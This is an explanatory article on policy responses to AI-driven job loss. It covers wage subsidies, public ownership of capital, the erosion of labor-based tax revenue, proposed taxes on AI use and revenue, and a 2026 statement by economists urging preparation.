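In the main example, people do 57% of the tasks after AI arrives. A 2% subsidy raises their share of income from 57% to about 58.2%. By Fornaro and Wolf's formulas, that would eventually be enough to keep everyone employed, even if the central bank never cut interest rates. The subsidy would cost about 1.2% of output, or nearly $400 billion a year in an economy the size of the United States.

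A subsidy this small is effective in the model because workers spend all of it, while the owners who pay for it barely reduce their consumption. Real workers would save some of the money or use it to repay debts, so the government would probably have to spend more.

A wage subsidy also addresses the combination of weak hiring and rising prices. Extra government spending usually supports jobs but raises prices. A subsidy lowers firms' costs, so they can charge less and hire more. If the economy is already at full employment, though, the extra spending by workers forces the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment. Fornaro and Wolf therefore want governments to set the size of the subsidy carefully.

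Congress can subsidize wages quickly. In December 2010 it cut workers' payroll tax by two percentage points, and the cut took effect two weeks later, on January 1. But most of the money from a wage subsidy would go to people who still have jobs. It would help an unemployed accountant only if it persuaded someone to hire her. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy is too small to affect which tasks firms automate. A much larger one could use public money to keep people in jobs that software does better.

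### Giving everyone a share of the capital

If AI moves income permanently from workers to owners, governments could make everyone an owner. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) review the main proposals and conclude that two are most likely to reduce inequality permanently: *universal basic capital*, which gives every citizen a stake in productive assets, and a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

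One argument is that if AI could do every essential kind of work, the scarce resource would be the computers and robots it runs on, and almost all income would eventually go to their owners. A policy that draws only on wages would then have almost nothing to share.

Ownership is very unequal now. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of about 0.42 for income before taxes and transfers, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

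Public investment funds take a long time to grow. Suppose the US government puts 1% of national output into a fund every year, the fund earns 4% after inflation, and it pays out all of its earnings. After ten years it would be worth about 10% of output and pay each American roughly $370 a year. Alaska created a fund in 1976 to invest part of its oil revenue for residents, and paid the first dividend in 1982.

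An existing federal program is slower still. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, with a $1,000 federal deposit for each American born from 2025 through 2028. The first of these children generally can't withdraw the money until 2043.

A government that needed to act quickly could borrow money to buy shares, or require companies to issue new ones to it. Syed and colleagues propose that companies receiving major public research grants, computing resources or contracts give 1–5% of their equity to a public fund. Even this would pay only small dividends at first, so public ownership would do little for workers laid off next year, though it is a good way to respond to a permanent fall in labor's share of income.

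### When the tax base shrinks too

Governments raise much of their money by taxing work. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing a worker. If a company spends $90,000 a year on an employee, the government gets about $30,000. Suppose the company replaces her with AI that costs $30,000. Its profit rises by $60,000, and at the US corporate rate of 21% it pays $12,600 more in tax. The government loses about $17,400 a year and also has to pay unemployment benefits.

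The government may get some of the lost tax revenue back from the AI supplier or the company's shareholders. But shareholders generally pay tax on a gain only when they sell, and American companies can now deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. The AI supplier may also be in another country.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, by Leonard Wossnig, explores that last problem. It simulates 2,000 households in a country that uses a great deal of foreign AI. The AI's owners charge much more than the service costs them to provide, and take the difference out of the country as license fees. Wossnig sets this profit at a quarter of the value produced in office work and similar occupations, which comes to about 13% of the country's output. Companies can deduct the fees, so the ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing. Other taxes do better:

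| Tax | Revenue, % of output | Share of the country's capital owned by foreigners |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% on AI companies' local revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% on license fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Foreigners own so much because they use their profits to buy local companies. If they took the profits home as goods instead, they would own less, but the country would invest less and produce about a quarter less. Many of the AI companies and their owners are in the United States, so the US government could tax most of the profits through taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains, and the main problem there would be inequality.

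In the simulation, if AI companies respond to a tax by offering less AI, output falls to about 78% of what it would otherwise be. Tax revenue still rises with the rate, at least up to 40%. Wossnig also finds that the country can afford to support unemployed people without running down its public wealth if it taxes AI profits, but struggles if it relies on income tax.

The simulation doesn't test whether government support could prevent a collapse in demand. It assumes that the economy always produces at its potential, so businesses never run out of customers. The figures in the table are also averages over a long period after AI has spread. The size of the profits is assumed too, and Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money in mid-2026 and that OpenAI didn't expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030.

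A special tax on AI companies' profits would raise very little if layoffs came before the profits did, so governments would have to borrow at first or tax something else. A country that can borrow in its own currency could do so for several years, so a shrinking tax base threatens permanent support more than emergency support. American states have less room to borrow because nearly all of them must balance their budgets.

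### Taxing AI use

Several American proposals would tax the use of AI instead of profits. The investor Mark Cuban suggested charging AI companies a federal tax on each token. Mallory McMorrow, while running for the US Senate in Michigan, included a "Token Tax" in a plan to help displaced workers. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token charges, with the money reserved for people who lose their jobs. Dario Amodei mentioned a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for a tax on the energy that data centers use. None of these was law when Wossnig surveyed them in June 2026.

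The writer Dave Friedman has explained why a fixed tax per token is a bad idea. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the tax by using fewer, longer ones. Prices also fall so fast that no fixed rate would stay reasonable for long. In late 2022, a tax of 10 cents per million tokens would have added 0.5% to the price of $20 per million. By October 2024, the same quality of AI cost 7 cents per million, so the tax would have more than doubled the price.

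A tax set as a percentage of revenue avoids both problems. Friedman's other objection is that a tax on American providers would favor foreign ones. This objection is weaker if the government taxes AI sold to American customers, wherever the provider is based.

But a small levy on AI revenue wouldn't raise nearly enough. A 3% levy would cover the $340 billion in benefits in the earlier example only if AI revenue were over $11 trillion a year, about a third of everything the United States produces. At 10%, AI revenue would have to be $3.4 trillion. The International Monetary Fund and the Brookings Institution both prefer broader taxes on capital or consumption. Those would raise more money, and officials wouldn't have to decide which software counts as AI.

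### Economists call for preparation

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers published on July 13, 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it, and 16 Nobel laureates signed it. The four-sentence statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, and lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks. Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, added that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but might have only a few years to adapt to AI.

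Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signers included Paul Krugman on the left, Tyler Cowen on the right, and employees of AI companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also signed, and called for "collective, democratic choices" in a comment reported by ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

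They could agree partly because the statement recommends no particular policy. In it, they ask leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody tried to steer the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that AI companies were already pursuing a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

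Cochrane's objection is strongest against policies that try to steer companies toward certain kinds of AI, and much weaker against income support that starts only if people lose their jobs. A law that lengthened unemployment benefits whenever long-term unemployment rose would cost almost nothing if the pessimists were wrong, and it wouldn't slow any useful technology.

Congress has also considered smaller steps. In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make large companies report their AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The reports would help Congress notice a slow loss of jobs sooner, though companies would still have to decide which layoffs to blame on AI. The bill would not pay laid-off workers. For now, most Americans who lose their jobs to AI have to rely on ordinary unemployment insurance.
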